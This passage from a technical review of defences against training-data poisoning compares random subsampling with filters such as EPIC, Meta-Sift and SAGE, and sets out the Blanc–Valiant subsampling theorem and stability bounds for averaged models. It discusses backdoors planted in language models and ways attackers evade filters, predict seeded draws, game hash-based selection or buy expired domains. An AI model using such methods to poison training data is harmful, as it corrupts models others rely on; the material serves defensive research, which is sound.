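This suggests that attacks tied to a rare trigger should depend on the number of poisoned examples, while attacks that change behaviour on ordinary inputs should depend on their share. The gibberish and language-switching backdoors fit the first pattern. The hidden preference without a trigger and the loss of general quality fit the second, since clean text teaches the model ordinary behaviour in the same situations the attacker wants to influence. This explanation is inferred from a linear classifier, and the researchers offer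 other explanations or none. Draganov and colleagues think their attack may exploit associations between wording and subject that models learn in pretraining, but they regard the cause as an open question.

Some findings do not fit the sketch well. Souly and colleagues found that when many poisoned examples shared a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that success depends on the number of successive training steps that include poison. When poison is rare, this makes no practical difference, because almost every poisoned document is the only one in its batch. The effect of batch size fits even less well. In the linear classifier, smaller batches give each poisoned example more influence, but in Clarke and colleagues' experiments with number lists, small batches prevented the backdoor from forming.

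Clean data can also weaken a backdoor after the model has learned it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. If the defender trains to convergence with a penalty on large weights, the penalty counteracts growth in the sticker's weight, just as clean photographs counteract changes to the redness weight. The final size of the sticker's weight then depends on the share of poisoned examples again, even for a rare trigger. Subsampling may therefore affect a small classifier trained for hundreds of epochs differently from a language model trained on its corpus once.

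Draganov and colleagues also built a version of their attack in which the hidden preference appears only after certain triggers, using 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. Varying the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in that version would be a good test of whether having a trigger matters. If it does, training on a random half of the data should weaken this version when the attacker has few poisoned examples beyond the number needed, but should leave the version without a trigger as strong as before.

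## Random deletion compared with removing suspected examples

On average, random deletion does not change the share of the training data that is poisoned. To lower that share without adding new data, the defender has to delete poisoned examples at a higher rate than clean ones, and so has to judge which examples look poisoned. This kind of filtering is called data sanitization.

The basic filter scores each training example by how odd it looks, drops the highest-scoring examples and trains on the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied one of the simplest versions, which drops every example whose features are too far from the average for its class. In the road-sign example, it would remove a point labelled "speed limit" deep inside the stop-sign cloud. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses a neural network's internal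 features instead. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data, scores each example along the direction in which those features vary most, removes the top scorers and retrains. In tests on CIFAR-10, the retrained network handled ordinary and triggered images about as well as a network trained on clean data.

Suppose a filter removes a fraction u of the poisoned examples and a fraction v of the clean ones. The poison share afterwards is

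r(1 − u) / (r(1 − u) + (n − r)(1 − v)),

or roughly (r/n) · (1 − u)/(1 − v) when poison is rare. Under random deletion, u and v both average 1 − q. If a filter's v is larger than its u, the remaining data is more heavily poisoned than a random subset would be.

### EPIC: dropping isolated examples

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents EPIC, a filter against attacks that slightly alter training images to change the model's prediction for one test image. EPIC uses the gradients of training examples. An example's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce the error on that example.

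An attacker may want a model to classify a photograph of a bird as a dog, as in *MetaPoison*. In a method called gradient matching, the attacker alters photographs of dogs so that their gradients resemble the one the bird photograph would produce if it were labelled "dog". Training on the altered photographs then has much the same effect as training on the mislabelled bird.

Most of the altered photographs contribute little. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of 500 poisoned images and found that about 8% of them, or 40, were responsible for the attack's success when a network was trained from scratch. With only faint changes allowed, few photographs can be moved close enough to the required gradient. Those that get there have left the rest of their class behind, and because each started from a different photograph, their gradients also differ from one another for much of the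 training. EPIC looks for this isolation:

1. Train on all the data for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Estimate every example's gradient, using only the part at the network's last layer to save time.
3. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are actual examples picked so that every other example has a similar gradient to at least one of them. Medoids make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.
4. Assign each example to its nearest medoid, and drop every medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
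5. Train on the remaining data for several epochs, then repeat from step 2.

The main test used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 500 altered images and a different target. After 200 epochs of training, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
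| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

EPIC did less well against a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent. It cut the attack's success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, but accuracy fell by about six points.

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with random subsets of the same size only on how closely the average gradient matched that of the full data. EPIC matched it more closely, which helps to explain why accuracy holds up. Yang and colleagues didn't report an attack success rate for random subsets. A random subset would keep a fraction q of the roughly 40 effective images, but the study doesn't show how many must be removed before the attack fails.

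### Filters that did worse than chance

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, did use random selection as a baseline. They tested whether five existing scores could pick 1,000 clean images, 100 from each class, out of poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The attacks were relabelling cats as dogs, a clean-label backdoor (Narcissus), a clean-label attack on a single test image (Poison Frogs) and a backdoor with changed labels (BadNets). The table shows what percentage of the 100 images chosen from the attacked class were clean:

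| Selection method | Relabelled cats | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Distance from class average | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Distance from a class centre reconstructed from the trained model | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62.0 |
| Spectral score | 82.7 | 94.0 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| Loss early in training | 69.0 | 82.0 | 92.4 | 67.0 |
| Influence of each example on its own loss | 72.0 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

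Every score did worse than random selection against at least one attack, though sometimes only slightly. In the worst case, all 100 images chosen as clean were poisoned. The early-loss score shows how this can happen. It treats images with low loss (a small training error) as suspicious because networks tend to learn backdoored images quickly. Mislabelled images have high loss, so the score tends to choose them as clean. In another test, with 20% of all labels flipped at random, about 90% of the images the score chose were mislabelled.

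Human inspection also failed against some attacks. Professional annotators caught about nine in ten poisoned images when the labels were wrong, but missed over 86% when the attacker had changed only the pixels, compared with about 90% for random guessing.

Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, searches for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. In tests of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, none of the 1,000 images it selected each time were poisoned. However, it can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model, so the selected images serve as a trusted reference set for other defences. These defences need the set to be very pure. One poisoned image among 100 cut the detection rate of one such defence from 99.95% to 3.11%.

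### Starting from a few known poisons

The filter in *SAGE* needs a few examples that an expert has already checked. On CIFAR-10 it uses 22 by default: two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The filter then averages their labels (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), weighted by similarity, and removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert picking at random would need to check about 200 on average to find two poisoned ones, and would have to recognise them.

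*SAGE* also reports new tests of EPIC, Meta-Sift and Deep k-NN. Deep k-NN removes images whose label differs from the most common label among their nearest neighbours. The paper adapts Meta-Sift to discard the 1,000 images it ranks lowest. The results below are averages over 20 poisoned datasets per attack, each with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. In the Bullseye Polytope attack, the altered images surround the target image in feature space, and the defender trains only the last layer of an existing network. The fourth column gives the number of poisoned images that a random deletion of the same size would catch, calculated here from the number removed.

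| Attack and defence | Images removed | Poisoned images removed | Expected from random deletion | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94.6% |
| SAGE | 832 | 496 | 8 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 363 | 176 | 4 | 0% | 93.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 84 | 10 | 35% | 92.4% |
| EPIC | 9,237 | 481 | 92 | 15% | 94.6% |
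| Gradient matching, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 9 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 2 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 10 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 202 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE cut the poison share from 1% to 0.04% or less in both cases. Against gradient matching, EPIC removed 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poison, so the poison share rose to about 1.5%. Even so, the attack failed in 19 of 20 trials. This could be because the 60 poisoned images EPIC removed included most of the effective ones.

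Deep k-NN removed only 225 images, 39 of them poisoned, yet the attack success rate fell from 95% to 10% and accuracy fell by almost five points. Removing less than half a per cent of the images should not reduce accuracy that much, so the retrained networks probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack. Deleting 225 images at random and retraining in the same way would have shown how much of the improvement came from the filter.

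SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. Their success rates fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

### Choosing an informative subset

Dataset pruning and coreset selection are methods for finding a small subset that trains a model nearly as well as the full dataset, usually to save computation. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) use the idea as a defence in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. Networks quickly become confident about backdoored images and so learn little from further training on them. Selecting the images about which the network is least certain therefore tends to leave out the backdoored ones.

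They first tried standard selection methods on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by one backdoor. Methods based on uncertainty chose subsets with a poison share below 5%, but the results varied widely from run to run and most did not reliably stop the attack. Their own method measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. H is zero when the network puts all its confidence in one class. The method averages each image's entropy over 40 epochs, which smooths out the variation between epochs. It also partly reverses the network's learning of the most uncertain images in each epoch, to separate them further from the poisoned ones. The defender then trains a new model on the images with the highest averages.

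Against eight backdoors on CIFAR-10, this method kept 54% to 58% of the images and cut the poisoned share to between 0% and 0.54%. A random 55% of the data would contain about 1,375 of the 2,500 poisoned images, while the worst selected subset contained about 150. Attack success rates fell from at least 95% to under 6%, and average accuracy was 94.38%, compared with 94.41% without a defence. Total training time on three datasets ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 times that of ordinary training. Each of five earlier defences let at least one of the eight attacks succeed more than half the time.

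The method depends on poisoned images being easy to learn. All eight attacks tested were backdoors. Preferring uncertain images might favour mislabelled ones, as the early-loss score did.

### How little testing random subsets have had

Apart from the random-removal control by Draganov and colleagues described earlier, few studies appear to have directly tested whether training a single model on a random subset defends against poisoning.

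Zeng and colleagues tested whether a random subset of poisoned data could replace the 1,000 trusted images that a backdoor-removal method needs. They applied the method to a road-sign classifier with a BadNets backdoor. With 1,000 images drawn at random, the attack success rate was 96.55%, almost the same as with no defence. With 1,000 images chosen by Meta-Sift, it was 10.65%. The random subset was a poor substitute for trusted data in this test, but the result doesn't show what happens when a defender trains on a random subset.

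*SAGE* reports that on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 images, EPIC removed 40% of all images but only 35% of the 250 poisoned ones, slightly fewer than a random draw would be expected to remove. The success rate of Bullseye Polytope stayed at 30%. This suggests that a random draw at a keep rate of 0.6 would not have stopped the attack either, although EPIC does not choose at random and the rate is based on only six successes in 20 trials. When SAGE removed half of the poisoned images and hardly any clean ones, two attacks succeeded instead of six, but with so few trials that difference could be chance.

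### When the attacker knows the filter

An attacker can corrupt a filter that learns from poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues showed this with a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, protected by filters based on class centres. When the filters used the true centres, which a real defender would not know, none of the attacks they tried raised the error rate above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The error rate could reach 40% when the filters estimated the centres from the poisoned data, because the attacker could shift them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, evaded a broad range of common filters by designing poisoned examples that met the filters' criteria for normal data.

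Newer filters may be harder to evade. Zeng and colleagues altered poisoned images to get high rankings from Meta-Sift, but none of its top 1,000 images was poisoned. *SAGE* reports no such test but points out that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that the two known ones would reveal less about the rest. Doing so might also make each poisoned image less effective.

A uniform random draw gives every example the same chance of being kept, whatever its content, so the attacker can only get more poisoned examples through by planting more. However, the defender loses more clean data than by removing suspected examples. SAGE removed 480 of the 500 gradient-matching images by discarding about 900 images in all, whereas a random draw would have to discard about 48,000 of the 50,000 to remove as many.

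## Attackers who see the data before they corrupt it

Random subsampling reduces the number of poisoned examples and also keeps the attacker from knowing which examples the model will learn from. Some attacks depend on that knowledge. For example, removing two votes changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena, but only someone who had all the votes could have found those two.

An adaptive attacker sees the drawn data before corrupting it, while an oblivious attacker must commit beforehand. "Drawn" refers here to the n training examples that come in from the outside world. The defender's own draw of m examples happens later. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give the standard example of each:

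- The adaptive attacker looks at all n clean examples and then alters any r of them in any way.
- The oblivious attacker changes the source of the data before anyone samples from it. The altered source may differ from the original in at most a fraction r/n of its probability, and the n examples are then independent draws from it.

The oblivious attacker still knows a lot, including the learning method and the original source. In the road-sign example, this attacker could arrange for 2% of submitted photographs to be stop signs with a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit", but couldn't tailor them to the other photographs in the training set.

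A toy example adapted from *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an attacker can gain by seeing the data first. Suppose a program receives a million tosses of a fair coin and raises an alarm if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker who biases the coin slightly leaves the chance of an alarm at about 1%. An adaptive attacker counts the heads, changes at most 50 tosses and triggers the alarm every time. If the program instead counts heads in a random half of the tosses, the count has a standard deviation of about 250, so the chance of an alarm returns to about 1%, whichever tosses the attacker changed.

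### What seeing the data is worth

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) gives a more realistic case in feature selection, the task of working out which of many measurements affect an outcome. It studies the Lasso, a standard method that fits a linear formula and pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. One experiment used data with 300 examples and 500,000 features. With so many features, a few irrelevant ones will look almost relevant by chance in any given sample, and a little poison is enough to get one of them selected. An adaptive attacker can search the sample for the irrelevant feature that is easiest to get selected. An oblivious attacker has to guess, even with perfect knowledge of the data's source, and needed far more poisoned examples on average.

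Deng and colleagues also compared the two attackers on a classifier with a straight boundary through the centre of a round cloud of points. Their proof implies that with 1% poison and a large training set, an adaptive attacker can cause an error rate of at least about 0.5%, while an oblivious one can add at most about 0.02% on average. This gap probably overstates the value of hiding the sample, because the oblivious attacker in the proof doesn't know where the true boundary lies, and the 0.02% is an average over all its possible positions. Real attackers know something about the correct classification, such as what stop signs look like. One who knew the boundary could place poison beside it and do nearly as well as the adaptive attacker without seeing any training data.

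For many other tasks, seeing the data first gives an attacker little advantage. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) note in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that estimating an average or fitting a linear regression takes about as much data against either kind of attacker, and they think a difference is unlikely in classification too.

Many practical poisoning attacks are oblivious. Deng and colleagues put random label flipping in this group, along with attacks that surround a target image with poisoned images in feature space. Attacks that optimise the poison against the rest of the training set are adaptive.

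### The subsampling filter

Blanc and Valiant proved in 2024 that random subsampling removes the adaptive attacker's advantage if the original dataset is large enough. Their procedure, the subsampling filter, has three steps:

1. Collect n examples, more than the learning algorithm needs.
2. Let the attacker inspect and corrupt them.
3. Draw m of them at random without replacement, and run the algorithm on those alone.

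The theorem compares this procedure with the same algorithm run on m examples from a source that an oblivious attacker has corrupted. For any yes-or-no question about the result, such as whether the model misreads a certain stop sign, the highest probability of "yes" that each attacker can achieve differs by at most ε, provided that

n = O(m⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴).

The O means "up to a constant factor", and the theorem does not specify the constant. If ε is 0.1 and an oblivious attacker could make the model misread the sign at most 5% of the time, an adaptive attacker facing the filter could do so at most 15% of the time.

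The quantity d is the number of versions of a single example that the attacker could put in the training set, including the unaltered one. It is 2 for an attacker who can only delete examples, because each example is either kept or deleted, and also 2 for an attacker who can only flip labels between two classes. For an attacker who can replace an example with anything, d is the number of all possible examples.

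The result covers every kind of corruption that can be defined by giving each possible change to an example a weight, which is infinite if the change is forbidden, and requiring the average weight over the dataset to be at most 1. It also covers some attackers who see only part of the data, such as one who posts to a website knowing the earlier posts but not the later ones.

### Why the proof works

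The easier half of the proof shows that the adaptive attacker is at least as strong as the oblivious one. An attacker who sees the data can ignore it and imitate one who doesn't.

The harder half of the proof must show that the filter leaves an adaptive attacker no stronger than an oblivious one. It isn't enough to look for one oblivious attack that produces the same subsamples, because there may be none, even for coin tosses. Suppose an adaptive attacker may alter up to half of the tosses of a fair coin. The attacker can see which side came up less often and turn those coins over, so that the whole dataset, and therefore every subsample, is all heads half of the time and all tails the other half. No single coin, whatever its bias, produces such subsamples.

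An oblivious attacker who picks "always heads" or "always tails" at random and commits to it produces exactly these subsamples. Blanc and Valiant prove that a random choice among oblivious attacks can always imitate the adaptive attacker to within ε. The success rate of a random choice is the average over its options, so at least one of those attacks must succeed at least as often as the random choice does.

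To build this imitation, they imagine revealing k of the corrupted examples. In the coin case, revealing one toss shows whether the dataset is all heads or all tails, so the other tosses are then known. In general, the adaptive attacker's choices can make the examples depend on one another in complicated ways. The pinning lemma, which researchers in statistical physics and computer science discovered independently, shows that revealing enough examples weakens this dependence. Once k is about m² ln d/ε², a random m of the examples behave almost like independent draws, as they would under an oblivious attack.

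The imitation must also stay within the oblivious attacker's budget. The k revealed examples can carry at most k ln d units of information about the other clean examples, because the attacker has only d options for each. Spread over the dataset, this information causes an error of about m√(k ln d/n), which is small when n is large. Keeping the error below ε requires an n of about m² k ln d/ε². Substituting the value of k gives the m⁴ (ln d)²/ε⁴ in the theorem.

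### How much data the theorem asks for

For a subsample of 1,000 examples with ε = 0.1 and d = 2, the formula gives a dataset size of about 5 × 10¹⁵, up to the unknown constant. If the attacker can replace whole CIFAR-10 images, ln d is about 17,000 and the size rises to about 3 × 10²⁴. If the constant is 1, the 400 million images of LAION-400M would be enough for a subsample of about 17, again with ε = 0.1 and d = 2.

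Defenders can't use these numbers to choose a keep rate, because the theorem gives an amount of data that is enough for every algorithm and every attack of the permitted kind. A particular case may need much less. For example, keeping half of the coin tosses was enough to defeat the attack on the alarm. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who are unsure which kind of attacker they face should try subsampling. This is a reasonable suggestion, but the theorem doesn't show that subsampling helps at keep rates such as 0.1 or 0.5.

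Earlier bounds were smaller but covered fewer cases. Blanc and colleagues had conjectured the general result and proved two special cases. The first concerns algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of photographs with more than a certain amount of red. Given enough data, these algorithms resist adaptive attackers as well as they resist oblivious ones, even without subsampling, because a small change to a large sample cannot move an average far. In the second case, the attacker can only add examples, and an n of about m⁴ ln d/ε² is enough, or roughly 10¹⁸ for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Additions are easier to analyse because the possible additions are the same whatever the clean data look like, whereas the effect of deleting the fifth example depends on what that example is.

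They also proved that if any method can neutralise the adaptive attacker using a certain number of examples, subsampling can do so using roughly the square of that number. Another method could therefore need fewer examples, but it could not succeed on a problem where subsampling would fail however many examples it had.

### Why some increase is unavoidable

Blanc and Valiant use a counting problem to show that n sometimes has to be much larger than m. In this problem, a program must estimate how many different items a source contains, when all are equally likely. It can do this by looking for repeats, which appear sooner when the source contains fewer items.

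In 4,000 draws from a million different items, there are about eight repeated pairs on average, and almost always at least one. An oblivious attacker who removes 2% of the items from the source barely changes this. If the defender instead collects 40,000 draws and keeps a random tenth, the full set contains about 800 repeated pairs. An adaptive attacker can delete one member of each pair, 2% of the data, and leave no repeats. Every subsample of 4,000 then looks as if it came from a far larger collection. Subsampling gives no protection here, because a subsample can't contain repeats that are missing from the full set. In general, the number of examples needed to solve this problem is close to the square root of the number of items when the attacker is oblivious, and close to the number of items itself when the attacker is adaptive.

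Canonne and colleagues found a milder gap in the standard statistical problem of deciding whether a bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions is centred on zero. If m examples are enough against an oblivious attacker who adds data, an adaptive one can raise the requirement to about m^(4/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this would turn 1,000 examples into about 10,000. Their evidence suggests that algorithms that run in practical time need the larger number against either attacker, so the gap disappears for them.

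The dependence on d is also partly unavoidable. For some algorithms the filter needs an n of at least m ln d, ignoring smaller factors, so the guarantee weakens as the attacker's options multiply. With infinitely many options it can fail completely. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) proves that if a program can learn to describe an unknown source from clean samples, some program can also do so when an oblivious attacker adds data. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a family of sources that can be learned from clean samples but not against an adaptive attacker, however many examples the defender collects. They call the construction "somewhat contrived", and it needs an unlimited range of possible examples. Stored images and texts of limited size have a finite range, so the filter's guarantee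 applies to them, though with a very large d.

### What the filter leaves in place

By the theorem, subsampling makes an adaptive attacker no worse than an oblivious one, which helps only if the learning algorithm already withstands the oblivious one. The expected share of poisoned data stays the same after subsampling, so the algorithm still has to cope with it. Even an algorithm designed for this makes errors. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) presents a learner whose error rate against an adaptive attacker is about 1.5 times the corrupted share, or about 3% when 2% of the data is corrupted. The paper proves that no better guarantee is possible when nothing is known about the source.

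Backdoors show the limit most clearly. An attacker who puts stickers on stop signs doesn't need to see the other photographs, and the gibberish backdoor worked with documents placed at random. If such an attack works on m examples from a corrupted source, the theorem implies that an adaptive attacker can do about as well against the filter. Any protection then has to come from the smaller number of poisoned examples.

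The theorem's comparison is also with an algorithm trained on m examples, so a defender who discards most of the data to satisfy the theorem gets the accuracy of a model trained on the small set.

### Draws the attacker can predict

All these results assume that the defender draws the subsample after the attacker has finished, and that the attacker can't foresee the draw. Blanc and colleagues give this as the reason the filter works. The attacker may know the keep rate, the code and all n examples, as long as the random choice stays secret. Deng and colleagues similarly compare hidden training data to the secret randomness that cryptography relies on.

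Computers usually produce random choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same choices. If a defender publishes code with a fixed seed, anyone who knows the size and order of the dataset can work out which positions it will select. In the earlier case of 20 poisoned examples among 10,000 and a subsample of 1,000, a secret draw selects about two of the poisoned examples. An attacker who can predict the draw can alter 20 examples that will be selected, which raises the poison share of the subsample from 0.2% to 2%. Training on the full dataset would have been safer, because its poison share is only 0.2%.

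Attackers who can't choose positions may still be able to exploit a predictable selection rule. Some data pipelines decide whether to keep an example by applying a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to its content. At a keep rate of 0.1, an attacker who knows the function can make small changes to a poisoned example until one version is kept, which takes ten attempts on average. Publishing a subset as a list of web addresses creates the same problem if users download the content later, because an attacker can buy only the expired domains on the list.

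A partial leak may matter less. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on two small, noisy medical datasets, an attacker who had seen half of the examples couldn't identify the feature that was easiest to attack. On MNIST, which is less noisy, seeing a smaller share of the examples was enough to help the attacker.

A defender can avoid these problems by generating the seed only after freezing the dataset. Publishing the seed after training lets others reproduce the draw, but anyone who retrains on data that an attacker could have changed since then needs a new seed.

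## How far one example can move the decision boundary

Even when the draw is secret, some poisoned examples usually reach the model. The damage depends on how far each one can move the decision boundary. Training on one random subset generally doesn't reduce that distance on average. Averaging many such models can reduce it, mainly for examples that would otherwise have an unusually large effect.

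### One subsample

Most training methods minimise the average error over the training set, which gives each of the n examples a weight of 1/n. In a subsample of m, each surviving example has a weight of 1/m, and its chance of surviving is m/n. Its expected weight is therefore

(m/n) · (1/m) = 1/n,

the same as in the full set. At a keep rate of 0.1, a poisoned example has ten times its usual weight in a tenth of all draws and no weight in the rest.

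Suppose a very simple road-sign classifier puts the boundary halfway between the average roundness of the stop signs and that of the speed-limit signs. If the training set has 1,000 photographs of stop signs and the attacker changes the roundness of one by 100 units, the stop-sign average moves by 0.1 and the boundary by 0.05. If the defender keeps a random 100 of the 1,000, the altered photograph appears in a tenth of the possible subsamples, but moves the boundary by 0.5 when it does.

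Suppose also that the honest photographs are so alike that leaving some out hardly moves the boundary. Subsampling then cuts the chance of misreading a new sign from 100% to 10% if the sign is 0.02 from the boundary, on the side the boundary moves towards. If the sign is 0.2 away, subsampling raises that chance from zero to 10%.

The calculation assumes that an example's influence grows in proportion to its weight. This is exactly true for an average and roughly true for many methods when the weight is small. It is false for an example that already has nearly all the influence it could have. If subsampling keeps such an example, the extra weight adds little influence, so its average influence falls to about q times what it was.

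### The cap in a support vector machine

The support vector machine limits each example's influence by design. With y = 1 for "stop" and y = −1 for "speed limit", a linear SVM chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)).

The first term penalises large feature weights (‖w‖ is the length of w). The sum adds a charge for every example on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the user sets the constant C, the price of these errors. At the minimum,

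w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C,

so the boundary's direction comes from a weighted sum of training examples. Examples safely on the correct side have α_i = 0, and misclassified ones have α_i = C, however wrong they are. A mislabelled photograph deep inside the wrong cloud can therefore contribute at most C times its own features. This restrains the attacker only if the features have a limited range, as pixel values do. The photograph can also have indirect effects, because the α values of other examples change in response.

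The effect of subsampling on this cap depends on whether the defender adjusts C. In scikit-learn, C multiplies the sum of the errors and is 1 by default, whatever the size of the dataset. With a tenth of the examples and the same C, the sum has a tenth as many terms, so the penalty on large weights counts ten times as much relative to the average error. A defender who keeps a fraction q of the examples can restore the original balance by raising C to C/q.

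| Training set and setting | Cap on an example in the set | Cap averaged over all draws | Penalty relative to average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, C | C | C | 1/(Cn) |
| Subsample, C unchanged | C | qC | 1/(qCn) |
| Subsample, C raised to C/q | C/q | C | 1/(Cn) |
| Full set, C lowered to qC | qC | qC | 1/(qCn) |

The last row has the same average cap and the same penalty as the second. A defender can therefore lower the cap by lowering C, without discarding any data.

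Only poisoned photographs affect the weight of the earlier sticker feature (1 with a sticker, 0 without), so the weight's size is at most C times their number. With C = 0.1 and 20 poisoned photographs, a sticker can lower a score by up to 2, enough to turn a stop sign's score from 1.5 to −0.5. If two of the 20 survive subsampling and C stays at 0.1, the sticker can lower the score by at most 0.2, and the backdoor fails. Raising C to 1 to restore the balance would let the sticker lower the score by up to 2 again. Training on the full set with C = 0.01 would also limit the reduction to 0.2.

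Leaving C unchanged helps less when the attack uses features that clean photographs share. If the two clouds overlap, the boundary's position depends mostly on the clean examples near it, and the subsample has only a tenth as many of them. A poisoned example that survives subsampling then moves the boundary about ten times as far as it would in the full dataset, but it has only a one in ten chance of surviving, so its average influence stays roughly the same.

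### What averaging adds

Suppose each base model outputs a number between 0 and 1, such as its probability for "stop", and the defender averages the outputs over all possible subsamples of m examples. Pick any training example. Let A be the average output of the models whose subsamples contain it, and B the average output of the others. A fraction q of the subsamples contain the example, so the overall average is qA + (1 − q)B. Without the example, the average would be B. The difference is

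qA + (1 − q)B − B = q(A − B),

which cannot exceed q in size, because A and B both lie between 0 and 1. If the attacker alters the example instead of removing it, only A changes, so the same limit applies.

A model trained on a single subsample gives the same output on average, so its expected change is also at most q. With a keep rate of 0.1, a poisoned example may completely reverse that model's answer in a tenth of the draws, whereas it moves the full average by at most 0.1. If the full average for "stop" is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.5, no single example can change the answer.

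The limit cannot be lowered without knowing more about the base models. Soloff and colleagues show this with a method that outputs 1 if the test input appears in its training data and 0 otherwise. Adding one example identical to the test input changes the average output by exactly q. For several altered examples, the limit becomes the probability that a subsample contains at least one of them. Rose and Oprea prove that, when all the examples are distinct, this probability exactly equals the difference between the distributions of clean and poisoned subsamples. Certificates against larger attacks use this probability.

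### How many examples can have a large effect

Although one example can change the average by as much as q, only a few can come close to doing so for the same test input. Soloff and colleagues call a method (ε, δ)-stable if, for every training set and every test input, at most a fraction δ of the training examples would each change the output by more than ε if removed alone. They prove that the average over all subsamples is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

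δε² ≥ (1/(4(n − 1))) · q/(1 − q).

The theorem holds for any base method with outputs between 0 and 1. It makes no assumption about where the data came from, so it also covers a training set that already contains poison. For 1,000 training examples it gives these limits on ε:

| Examples allowed to exceed the limit | Limit at q = 0.5 | Limit at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| 10 (1%) | 0.158 | 0.053 |
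| None (worst-case limit) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The reason is that the examples share a limited amount of influence. Outputs between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 1/4 across subsamples, and whether one example is in a subsample is almost independent of whether another is. An output that depended entirely on the presence of one example therefore could not also depend strongly on the presence of a second. The squares of the changes caused by removing each example in turn add up to at most about q/(4(1 − q)). At q = 0.1 this limit is about 0.028, and an example that changes the output by the full 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum, so at most two examples can do so.

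Soloff and colleagues also construct a base method that comes within a constant factor of the bound, so a bound that holds for every method can't be much tighter. In practice, a defender averages N models rather than models trained on all possible subsamples, which adds random error. For N models, the theorem raises the limit from ε to ε + √((2/N) ln(4/δ′)) and the permitted fraction from δ to δ + δ′. With 1,000 models and δ′ = 0.01, the addition to ε is about 0.11, larger than most of the limits in the table. Soloff and colleagues note that keeping the guarantee at full strength takes about as many models as training examples, which is usually unrealistic.

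They tested the theorem on logistic regression with 500 simulated examples and 200 features, where leaving out one example can change the fitted model a lot. They left out each example in turn, refitted the model and recorded how much its prediction for a new input changed. They then did the same for an average of 10,000 models, each trained on a random 250 examples. According to the theorem, at most 25 of the 500 examples can change the average's prediction by more than 0.1 when left out. The average stayed within the theorem's limits, while ordinary logistic regression was far less stable.

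Doubling the training set to 1,000 examples made ordinary logistic regression stable too, and averaging models trained on 500 examples each was about equally stable. Both tests used a very small penalty on large weights, with C set to 1,000/n so that the total contribution of errors did not grow with the dataset. Stronger regularisation might also have stabilised the ordinary model.

An earlier result by Elisseeff and others, which Soloff and colleagues discuss, bounds the average change in a subbagged model's output when one example is removed. The bound is q times the average change in a base model trained on m examples. If removing one of those m examples changes the base model's output by about c/m, for a constant c, the bound is q · c/m = c/n, about the same as for one model trained on the full set. Averaging over subsamples therefore need not reduce the influence of a typical example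 when the base method is already stable.

### Several examples working together

The stability theorem covers the removal of one example at a time, and a small fraction of the examples can exceed its limit. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can try to ensure that these exceptions are all poisoned.

Examples that each have little effect can also have a large effect together. Suppose an attacker plants 20 copies of a photograph, and any base model that trains on at least one copy gives the wrong answer for a certain test sign. At a keep rate of 0.1, about 88% of the models train on at least one, so the copies together control the result. Removing one copy lowers the share to about 86.5%, which changes the average output by less than 0.014, well within the limits in the table.

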